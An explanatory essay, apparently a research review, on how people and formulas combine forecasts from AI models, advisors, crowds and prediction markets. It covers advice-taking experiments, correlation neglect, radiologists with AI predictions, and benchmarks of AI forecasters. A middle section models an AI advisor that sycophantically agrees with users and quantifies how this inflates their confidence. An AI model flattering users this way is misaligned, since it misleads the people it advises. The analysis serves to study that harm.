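Douven got a large improvement from a smaller record. Fifteen AI models gave probabilities without searching the internet, and a formula fitted to 160 earlier questions combined their forecasts on 94 later ones. The formula had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average. Since saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, much of this gain may have come from correcting overconfidence. The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', rather than simply picking the best models. It gave nine of the fifteen a negative weight, so a higher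 forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

A forecaster's record can also help decide whom to ask. Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five AI models, on 113 tournament questions. The best team used four of the models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out reduced the team's accuracy most because its forecasts were less like the others'. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

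Sometimes the best use of forecasters' track records is to rely on one forecaster. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict how well new ventures would do. The best AI model alone ranked the ventures more accurately than either that model combined with the best human or all 20 AI models combined. But nobody could have been sure which model was best until the outcomes were known.

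The more forecasters there are, the harder it is to learn how their errors are related. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that the number of past cases needed to find a nearly optimal way to combine forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of forecasters if their evidence can overlap in any way. That number doesn't have to grow if their evidence is independent given the outcome. In the ForecastBench study, most of the benefit of a larger team came from adding a third model, and teams of four or five did no better than teams of three.

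## How much of the gain do people keep, and when does advice make them worse?

Most people who get advice combine it with their own opinion in their heads, whereas a statistician can combine forecasts with a formula fitted to past outcomes. Psychologists have found that people usually move too little towards the advice, though this hurts their accuracy less than one might expect. Advice can also make people less accurate than they were before, mainly when it repeats what they already know.

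### The judge-advisor experiment

In the standard experiment, a participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then makes a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. In a sample question, the judge has guessed that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the advisor has said 1830. (It opened in 1869.) Psychologists measure the judge's response by the weight of advice:

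weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first estimates 1905, is advised 1830 and changes the estimate to 1875, the judge has moved 30 of the 75 years towards the advice, a weight of 40%. The weight is 0% if the judge ignores the advice and 100% if the judge adopts it.

The judges, who earned a bonus for accuracy, received advice from earlier students who were about as accurate as they were. The judges gave the advice an average weight of only 27%, but their average error still fell from 56.2 years to 44.8. Judges who knew less about history gave the advice more weight (33%) than those who knew more (20%).

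Two classic studies had found the same reluctance. According to Yaniv, the judges in Harvey and Fischer's 1997 experiment moved 20–30% of the way to the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that judges could tell good advice from poor advice but discounted both. Yaniv attributes this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 39%. The average varied between experimental conditions, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Judges gave a weight of 48% to advisors the researchers had described as good, 37% to those described neutrally and 32% to those described as poor. The judge's age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

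When judges knew nothing about the advisor's quality, they gave advice a weight of 35% on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. People may give advice more weight on future events than the experiments with historical dates suggest, but the second category also includes matters of opinion, such as ratings of a service. The overall average of 39% may be too high, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature, and because researchers usually count a move away from the advice as a weight of zero.

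### What moving too little costs

Suppose the judge's and advisor's estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent. Let J be the judge's error variance, A the advisor's, and w the weight of advice. The error variance of the final estimate is

(1 − w)²J + w²A

which is lowest when w = J/(J + A). Bednarik and Schultze, in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive this optimal weight. An advisor who is as accurate as the judge deserves 50%, and one with a third of the judge's error variance deserves 75%.

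If w* is the optimal weight, a little algebra gives

share of the possible gain that the judge keeps = 1 − (1 − w/w*)²

A judge who moves half as far as they should keeps 75% of the gain. One who moves twice as far as they should keeps none of it, and one who moves further still would have done better to ignore the advice. For a judge with an error variance of 1 who always gives advice a weight of 39%, the results are these:

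| Advisor's error variance | Optimal weight | Lowest possible error variance | Error variance at 39% | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 77% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 95% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 69% |

Yaniv's data fit this pattern. He used the true dates to calculate that the best weight for advice would have been 44% on average, while people actually gave it 27%. Giving every piece of advice 17 percentage points more weight would have reduced the final errors by only another 3–6%.

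But an average weight can hide larger losses. A judge who keeps their own estimate 61% of the time and adopts the advisor's the other 39% also has an average weight of 39%. This judge gains nothing if the advisor is no more accurate than they are and they can't tell which estimate is better. Bednarik and Schultze report that in four experiments by Soll and Larrick (2009), judges chose one of the two estimates nearly half of the time and took the plain average about 20% of the time. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people rejected the advice more often than they compromised. They seldom adopted it completely.

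People waste more of the possible gain when they have several advisors. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods and then showed them five other people's estimates. The students' average error fell from 91.2 calories to 76.2. Averaging all six estimates would have reduced it to 55.2, so the students kept about 40% of the available gain. They would have done slightly better by averaging two estimates picked at random. They kept their first answer in just over half of the cases.

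Another group saw six people's estimates without being told what the food was. Their average error was lower, at 66.0, because they had no opinion of their own to protect. But they were less confident than the students who knew the food (47% against 56%). In a second experiment, students who knew the food but hadn't stated a first estimate did no better than those who had, so not asking people for their opinion first doesn't remove the problem.

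### Averaging, choosing and misjudging the advisor

Taking the plain average requires no judgment about who is more accurate. If J and A are the error variances of the judge and the advisor, the average has an error variance of (J + A)/4. This is lower than that of the better estimate unless one person's error variance is at least three times the other's, which means typical errors about 1.7 times as large. At exactly that threshold, a judge who is more accurate than the advisor gains nothing by averaging.

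In Soll and Larrick's model, averaging the judge's and advisor's estimates is better than choosing one of them, unless the difference in skill is large and easy to see. Choosing becomes more attractive when the judge and advisor share a bias, because averaging can't cancel it.

A weighted average does better than plain averaging or choosing one estimate if the judge knows the difference in skill. Bednarik and Schultze calculate what happens when a judge overestimates their own accuracy, relative to the advisor's, by a factor of three. If the two are equally accurate, the judge gives the advice a weight of 25% and keeps 75% of the gain, while plain averaging would have kept all of it. If the advisor has half the judge's error variance, the judge gives the advice a weight of 40% and keeps 84%. In the second case, a judge with the same misconception who chooses the estimate they believe is better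 would stick with their own and gain nothing. Weighting loses less from this mistake because it always gives the better estimate some influence.

Telling people how good their advisor is may not be enough. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way dots were moving on a screen, with advice from seven artificial advisors. Some advisors were more accurate than the participant, some were less accurate, and one advisor's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. The researchers compared each final answer with the best one the participant could have reached using both judgments, both confidence levels and what they could have learned about the advisor.

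Participants adjusted their use of advice to suit each advisor and generally became more accurate, but they fell well short of this standard. The shortfall was largest with the better advisors, as one would expect of people who adjust their beliefs too little in response to advice. In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants how accurate and well calibrated both the participants and the advisor were, but the mistakes persisted.

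### Advice from algorithms

People say they prefer human advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated their preference on ten topics, from 0 for AI advice to 100 for human advice. The average was 63, and they preferred AI only on technology. The meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't feel they need personal treatment, and otherwise favour humans. The American Marketing Association's research summary *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports that people prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but not when they are only judging its content.

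The weight people give to advice in judge-advisor experiments suggests the opposite preference. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues gave participants identical advice under different labels. They also showed participants that the algorithm was good but imperfect, expecting this to put people off. In both studies, people discounted the advice less when they thought an algorithm had produced at least part of it.

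People don't always follow an advisor they trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or a human advisor. They found the language model more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but the final donations of people it advised did not differ from those of people who had a human advisor or no advisor. Advice about how much to give may work differently from advice about facts, since it partly concerns what people value.

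### Advice that repeats what the user knows

The optimal weights above assume that the advisor's errors are unrelated to the judge's. If the advice is the judge's own estimate with random mistakes added, its optimal weight is zero, and any move towards the advice makes the judge less accurate on average.

Yaniv tested similar advice. A computer shifted each student's first estimate up or down by 15 to 75 years, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. The students gave this advice a weight of about 30%, but their average error hardly changed, falling from 65.6 years to 63.4. They gave somewhat more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth, presumably because they could think of more reasons to believe it. Even uninformative advice may therefore prompt people to use what they know.

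An advisor's agreement can do more harm than an outlying estimate. If a user and an advisor both say 70% after reading the same report, a user who treats the advisor's estimate as new evidence counts the report twice and moves to 84%. This worsens their expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231. If a second advisor who read the same report also says 70%, the same mistake moves the user to 93% and gives them an expected score of 0.262, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% without reading anything.

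The weight of advice can't detect this mistake. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero.

Underweighting advice may not protect people when their advisors share a source. In an online discussion of the calorie experiments, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested that people who treat several opinions as one may be guarding against a shared source. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, replied that people in their earlier research gave too little credit to independent opinions that conflicted, and too much to opinions that agreed because they came from related sources. Like many people who consult several websites or AI systems, the participants had no particular reason to suspect that the sources were related.

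### When the penalty exceeds the value

Amin and colleagues describe such cases with an equation:

benefit of advice = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

Here v(A|H) is the marginal value of the advice, the gain a perfect reasoner would get from it. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the average squared gap between the user's final probability and the probability that all the evidence supports. When the user hears 70% and moves to 84%, the marginal value is zero and the penalty is 0.021.

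The equation assumes that the user made perfect use of their own evidence before hearing the advice. For a user who didn't, the fall in the expected Brier score is

v(A|H) + average squared gap before the advice − average squared gap after it

Advice with no new evidence therefore does harm when it moves people further from what their own evidence supports.

To find out when double counting does more harm than the new evidence does good, Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI system who each have some clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how strong each source is but, through correlation neglect, treats the two as independent. If t is the precision (one divided by the variance) of what everyone knows at the start, h the precision of the person's clues and a that of the AI's, the person's expected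 squared error with the AI's advice is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = t + h + a

Without advice, a person's expected error is 1/(t + h), which is 0.5 when t and h are both 1. If the AI's clues are half as strong as the person's and the overlap is 67%, a perfect reasoner could use the advice to lower the error to 0.483, but a person who neglects the overlap would raise it to 0.507.

Whether the person should use the AI, ignore it or let it decide depends on the overlap and on how strong the AI's evidence is. With the same starting values, the most accurate option is as follows, where the numbers give the strength of the AI's evidence as a multiple of the person's:

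| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (67%) | Below 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

The advice always helps when the person already knows less than half of the AI's evidence. Above half, a weak AI makes the person less accurate because they count the shared evidence twice, and only a strong enough AI makes up for this. When the overlap is high, the person with the AI is always less accurate than the better of the two alone.

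Building a stronger AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. In the model, an AI that gathers more clues from the same pool picks up new clues and ones people already have in roughly constant proportions, so the overlap changes only if the AI gets another kind of evidence or people change what they look at. Letting a strong AI decide alone is better only when the person misjudges the overlap, because someone who allowed for it correctly would always do at least as well with the AI's advice as the AI would alone.

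The model also leaves out people's tendency to underweight advice, which can limit the damage. If the user at 70% gives the advisor's supposed evidence only 40% of its full weight, they move to 77% rather than 84%, and their expected Brier score rises only to 0.214.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

An experiment on chest X-rays found both mistakes together. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also saw an AI system's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI's predictions, at least two weeks apart.

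The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate. The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's predictions. They became more accurate when those predictions were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain. Seeing the predictions also made the radiologists more accurate when they themselves were unsure, but less accurate when they were confident.

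Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists updated:

log odds after the AI's prediction = b × AI's evidence + d × radiologist's own log odds

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. A perfect reasoner would set b and d to 1 and count only what the AI's prediction adds to their own reading of the X-ray. In the version that fitted the data best, b was smaller than d, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated its evidence as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same image.

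According to the researchers' analysis, if the radiologists had only given the AI's predictions too little weight, the predictions would still have helped, but less than they could have. Treating the evidence as independent can make a radiologist worse. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked.

Because of these mistakes, most cases were best decided by either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few by a radiologist who could see the AI's predictions. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have been best decided by a radiologist with the AI's predictions.

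The experiment measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate medical AI is now. They are better evidence of how professionals combine a prediction with their own judgment, and about 60% of these radiologists had used AI tools before. Explaining the AI's predictions may not solve the problem either. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations did not make people rely on AI less when it was wrong, and sometimes made them rely on it more.

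### The advisor who agrees with the user

An advisor who tells a user what they want to hear can repeat the user's errors even if the two have no evidence in common. Researchers call this sycophancy when an AI system does it.

Suppose again that a user is correctly at 70%. An advisor has independent evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and gives only a yes or a no. If the advisor is honest, the user should move to 84% after a yes and to 50% after a no. Now suppose that the advisor sometimes ignores its evidence and simply agrees:

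| How often the advisor just agrees | Correct probability after a yes | Expected Brier score if the user knows this | Expected Brier score if the user thinks the advisor is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 84% | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 50% of the time | 75% | 0.199 | 0.206 |
| 75% of the time | 72% | 0.205 | 0.218 |
| Always | 70% | 0.210 | 0.231 |

Without advice, the user's expected score is 0.210. A user who trusts the advisor does worse than this if the advisor simply agrees with them more than about 58% of the time. A user who knows about the flattery never does worse than they would without advice, but still loses most of the benefit because the advisor withholds many of the warnings that should have moved them to 50%. When this advisor does disagree, its answer is as informative as an honest advisor's, because it never disagrees just to please the user.

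An advisor who always agrees does as much harm as one who has read the same report as the user, because in both cases the user becomes more confident without gaining any evidence. The harm grows with repetition, since each round of agreement seems to confirm the last.

Users may not recognise flattery. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated the more sycophantic advisors, both human and AI, as less manipulative. But sycophancy might have less effect on people who already discount advice, and the experiment measured donations rather than confidence in a forecast. It is therefore stronger evidence for the assumption that users don't notice flattery than for the size of the harm in the table.

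Developers can train AI systems to flatter less, and users can make flattery harder by asking for the advisor's estimate before revealing their own, so that the advisor has less to agree with. Users can then compare the two estimates, although they can't tell from the comparison whether both rest on the same evidence.

### When everyone has the same advisor

Advice can make each person more accurate while making the group's average estimate less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people estimate a quantity and all consult one advisor, who is as accurate as each of them and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Each person does best by giving the advice 50% weight, which halves their error variance. But every estimate now includes half of the advisor's error, which averaging can't remove.

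How much this matters depends on how similar people's errors were to begin with:

| Weight everyone gives the advisor | Each person's error variance | Group average, if people's errors were independent | Group average, if their errors had a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.301 |
| 39% | 0.52 | 0.152 | 0.264 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.325 |

If people's errors were independent, the group average was almost perfect before anyone took advice, and the advice makes it far worse. When everyone gives the advice a weight of 50%, any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the average of all 1,000 people is only as accurate as the average of two independent people, each with the new, higher accuracy.

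If people already shared many errors, a common advisor can also help the group, because the advisor's error partly replaces theirs. In this example, the group gains if everyone gives the advisor a weight of 39% but loses if everyone gives it 50%, even though 50% is better for each person individually. An advisor more accurate than the original group average would always help the group in this model, but few advisors are as accurate as the average of many independent opinions.

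The loss matters wherever people rely on the combined opinion, as in a committee, an election or a prediction market. It can also affect individuals. Someone who asks ten friends for their views may count an AI system's opinion ten times if all ten have consulted that system.

A group can avoid much of this loss by recording people's estimates before they see the advice, as judge-advisor experiments do, then averaging those estimates and adding the advisor's opinion once. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the best weight on the advisor is about 23%, with the rest on the group average, which lowers the error variance to 0.231. The best weight on the advisor falls to 0.1% if people's errors are independent.

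## Do AI forecasters know more than the public already does?

Most AI forecasters work from public sources, so they seldom have evidence that others couldn't find. They can still know more than someone who hasn't read those sources. This advantage shrinks if the person can look up a betting price or a crowd's forecast, which already reflects much of what the public knows. An AI system can therefore match the best human forecasters and still add little to a price or forecast that anyone can see for free.

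### Level with the best human forecasters

The best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, an ongoing test. Each round has 500 questions about future events. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

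In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The most accurate system, built by Cassi AI, writes its own search queries, gathers recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

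The institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters, so the data are not good evidence that either is more accurate. This doesn't prove that they are equal. The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026.

Good Judgment has an interest in the result of this comparison because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison partly because AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from 2024. The institute itself says that its statistical method for bridging that gap becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast* also points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. This could matter a lot, since trained forecasters did much better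 in teams than alone in the IARPA tournaments.

The institute planned a fresh round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament with up-to-date human forecasts. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI "bots" by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

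100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A typical gap of 0.26 points means that when the professionals gave 50% to what happened, the bots gave 49.9%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, which is like giving 50% to what happened when the bots gave 41%. By spring 2026 their lead had fallen to 1.25 points. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts that spring, so Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone doesn't apply.

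The best individual people may still be ahead of the best bots. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot in the summer, although they took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are much weaker than the best ten, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

AI systems have also done well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup in August. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

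Most of these systems are specialised. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI progress has also been hard to predict. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, but AI solved one.

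### Nearly everyone loses to the price

ForecastBench's prompts usually include the current price or crowd forecast for each market question, so a forecaster can score well by repeating that number. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reanalysed 423,396 forecasts to see which entries beat the market price. Of 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

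That allowance is necessary because some entries will beat the price by luck. An entry with no real advantage has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better in a single test. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries could plausibly be as accurate as the price, so about two of them should appear significantly better by chance. Two entries did appear significantly better: Cassi, whose Brier score was 0.022 lower than the price's, and the superforecasters' median, which was 0.017 lower.

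Dominus thinks these two results (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017) still deserve attention because other people had singled out both forecasters before the reanalysis. This is a fair argument for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the beginning. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard, so its selection may partly reflect luck.

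ForecastBench compares each forecast with the price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Dominus describes the entries as losing to the price they were shown, but they lost to this newer price, which was more accurate. On questions where both are known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. An entry could therefore improve on the price in its prompt and still lose. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than someone who copied the price from the prompt.

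The leaderboard uses an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. These were the approximate scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
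| Someone who copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models forecast far better when they saw the price, but they would have done better still by repeating it, because their adjustments made it less accurate on average.

Even a busy market's forecasts can be improved on. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters' forecasts for 16 races, made the day before the election, had a Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. The scores assume that the Democrat wins in Alaska, where the race was still undecided. The races were far from independent tests because they were all part of one election. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market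 did, and the Democrat won each time. A single correct judgment about the national mood could explain much of their lead.

### How a worse forecast can improve a better one

An AI system whose forecasts are less accurate than the market price may still be worth consulting, just as the haematologist's blood test helped a doctor who already had a more accurate scan. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) derives a formula for how much an AI forecast can add in this way.

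Let g be the price, f the AI model's forecast, and y the outcome (1 or 0). Write d = f − g for the disagreement between them and e = g − y for the price's error. Someone who moves a fraction λ of the way from the price to the model's forecast has an error of e + λd, so their expected Brier score is

average of (e + λd)² = average of e² + 2λM + λ²A

where M is the average of d × e and A is the average of d². The first term is the price's own score. The whole expression is lowest when λ = −M/A, and at that point it is lower than the price's score by

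M²/A

Tiwari and colleagues call this gain the "combination value". It depends on whether the model's forecast tends to be above the price when the price is too low and below it when the price is too high, not directly on how accurate the model is.

Suppose that the market says 70% for every event in some group. The model says 90% for half of them, which happen 74% of the time, and 50% for the rest, which happen 66% of the time. Then A = 0.04 and M = −0.008, so the best λ is 0.2 and the gain is 0.0016:

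| Forecast | Events for which the model says 90% | Events for which the model says 50% | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 70% | 70% | 0.2100 |
| Model | 90% | 50% | 0.2340 |
| Best combination | 74% | 66% | 0.2084 |

The model's forecasts are right about which events the market underrates, but they overstate the difference fivefold. Replacing the market price with the model's forecast would make predictions 11% worse, while moving the price a fifth of the way toward the forecast would make them slightly better. Setting λ to 1 in the formula also shows that if a model is less accurate than the price, the best weight for its forecast is always less than half.

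Even a model that has no information about the events can have some combination value. If prices are too extreme, moving them towards the forecasts of a model that always predicts 50% will improve them. To avoid crediting language models with such corrections, Tiwari and colleagues compared their combined forecasts with a recalibrated version of the outside forecast.

Four open-weight language models answered 4,974 yes-or-no questions without searching the web or seeing the outside forecast for each question, which came from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, which is 24.94% worse than the recalibrated outside forecast's 0.0757. A combination of forecasts, with weights learned from earlier questions, scored 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the recalibrated outside forecast.

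The models made these forecasts after the events. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's training data to end at least a month before the forecast date, but they can't rule out that some outcomes leaked into the data. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Why showing the model the price costs value

When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the outside forecast, the combination value fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. If the models had only moved every forecast the same fraction of the way towards the price, the value would not have changed. For example, if a model halves all its disagreements with the price, M falls to a half and A to a quarter, so M²/A stays the same. Someone combining the forecasts could undo the change by doubling λ.

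The value falls only if the disagreements become less closely related to the price's errors. In the example above, suppose the model is given the 70% price and still forecasts 90% for the first half of the events, but now forecasts 70% for the rest, so it no longer indicates that those events are overrated. A falls to 0.02 and M to −0.004, so the gain falls from 0.0016 to 0.0008. The model's own score improves from 0.234 to 0.222, so a benchmark that measures only accuracy would show progress even though the model had become less useful to anyone who already had the price.

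*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied "mention markets", where people bet on whether someone will say a particular word. The researchers gave a language model the market price and asked it to revise that price using other evidence. A mixture of the revised and original prices consistently beat the original price alone. This is consistent with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that half of the value remained after the models had seen the outside forecast.

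*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) provides less favourable evidence. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems itself, measured how much a model's forecast improves predictions that already use the market price. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the average gain was about 0.001 on the logarithmic score, and it didn't rise between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5-generation models. The gain from superforecasters was about 0.09, slightly more than the 0.078 the doctor gained from the haematologist's test. The superforecaster figure comes from only one round, with 23 superforecasters and 56 market questions.

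These were the institute's standard runs of each model, without elaborate research tools. Outside entries that did their own research added slightly more, though Vaticinus calls this signal fragile.

### What research adds

The investment firm Bridgewater built the AIA Forecaster to do such research. In the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), several AI agents independently search the news and make forecasts. A supervising agent looks for disagreements between them and runs more searches to resolve these. A formula then moves the result away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

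To find out what search and prices each contribute, Alur and colleagues tested versions of the system on 76 market questions from ForecastBench:

| Method | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Price alone | – | 0.096 |

When the system could search, its forecasts were more accurate than the market price, even if it wasn't shown that price. Seeing the price without being able to search was not enough to match it. Part of the system's lead may come from newer information, since the prices in ForecastBench's prompts are ten days old when forecasts are due. The sample is also small.

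Alur and colleagues then built a harder test from heavily traded markets in politics, economics and technology. Its 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each used at five dates. The AI system scored 0.1258, about 14% worse than the market price's 0.1106. But combining the two did better than either alone, because the system had found information in its research that was missing from the price.

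An AI forecaster that uses search is difficult to test on past events because search engines sometimes return articles written after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results revealed information from after that date, which may have made their system look slightly better than it was.

An AI can use public documents to improve on a public price. De Neufville attributes this to the amount of research an AI can do, and estimates that it does a week of his own work in half an hour. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Few traders are likely to have read these documents, although anyone could have.

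An AI that does research can also end up basing its forecast on the market price. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest rate decisions and found that it only matched the market. According to Good Judgment, the system wrote in its explanation of one forecast that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Someone who treated this forecast as independent confirmation of the market price would count that price twice.

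### How much a user can gain

Someone with no forecast to start from has the most to gain. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters and 0.145 for the public. Adopting the AI's forecasts would therefore reduce the public's error by about a quarter. The public's score is for the median of about 49 people's answers to each question. A typical individual would probably do worse than that median, and so would probably gain more.

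Many useful questions have no market. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models economists' registered plans for studies, mostly randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models couldn't search the web, and the results came out after their training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations. Always predicting zero gave an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave 0.035.

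Some of the model's remaining error came from random sampling error in the published effects, which no forecast could predict. In the 19 papers where Vivalt could subtract sampling error, the model's error was 0.0145 and the average's was 0.0323, so the model removed more than half of the error that a better forecast could have removed. Neither benchmark is an expert's forecast, though. A specialist who had read the same plans would probably beat both, so the model's advantage over a specialist could be much smaller.

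For someone who can see an existing forecast, the gain depends on where that forecast comes from. The study by Tiwari and colleagues gives these Brier scores for the main sources:

| Source of the existing forecast | Recalibrated forecast alone | Combined with AI | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFER (crowd) | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| ForecastBench crowd questions | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
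| Manifold (market) | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| Polymarket (market) | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |

The gain on Polymarket was too small to distinguish from zero. Participation seems to explain part of this pattern. Tiwari and colleagues divided each source's questions into four groups by how many people took part or how much they traded. The best combination gave the AI models a total weight of about 20% in the quietest group and about 3% in the busiest. In a related test, the gain in Brier score fell from 0.0020 in the quietest group to 0.00015 in the busiest. Busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways, so this doesn't show that extra traders caused the difference.

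For a thin market or a small crowd, a reasonable estimate is therefore that adding an AI forecast reduces error by about 5%, and probably more with a current system that searches the web. In the AIA experiment, combining the search-based forecast with the market price reduced error by 22% compared with the price alone, but 76 questions are too few to rely on that figure. For a liquid market, the likely gain is around 1% or less with models like those in Tiwari's study. Better research might raise that gain, as the AIA results suggest, but nobody has shown a large gain over many independent questions.

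Users get these gains only if they give the AI's forecast roughly the right weight. With Tiwari's models, the best weight is about 20% in the quietest markets and 3% in the busiest, and more than twice the best weight makes forecasts worse than ignoring the advice. People in advice experiments give advice an average weight of 39%, which would lose nearly all of the gain in a quiet market and make forecasts worse in a busy one.

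## What happens when people forecast with an AI's help?

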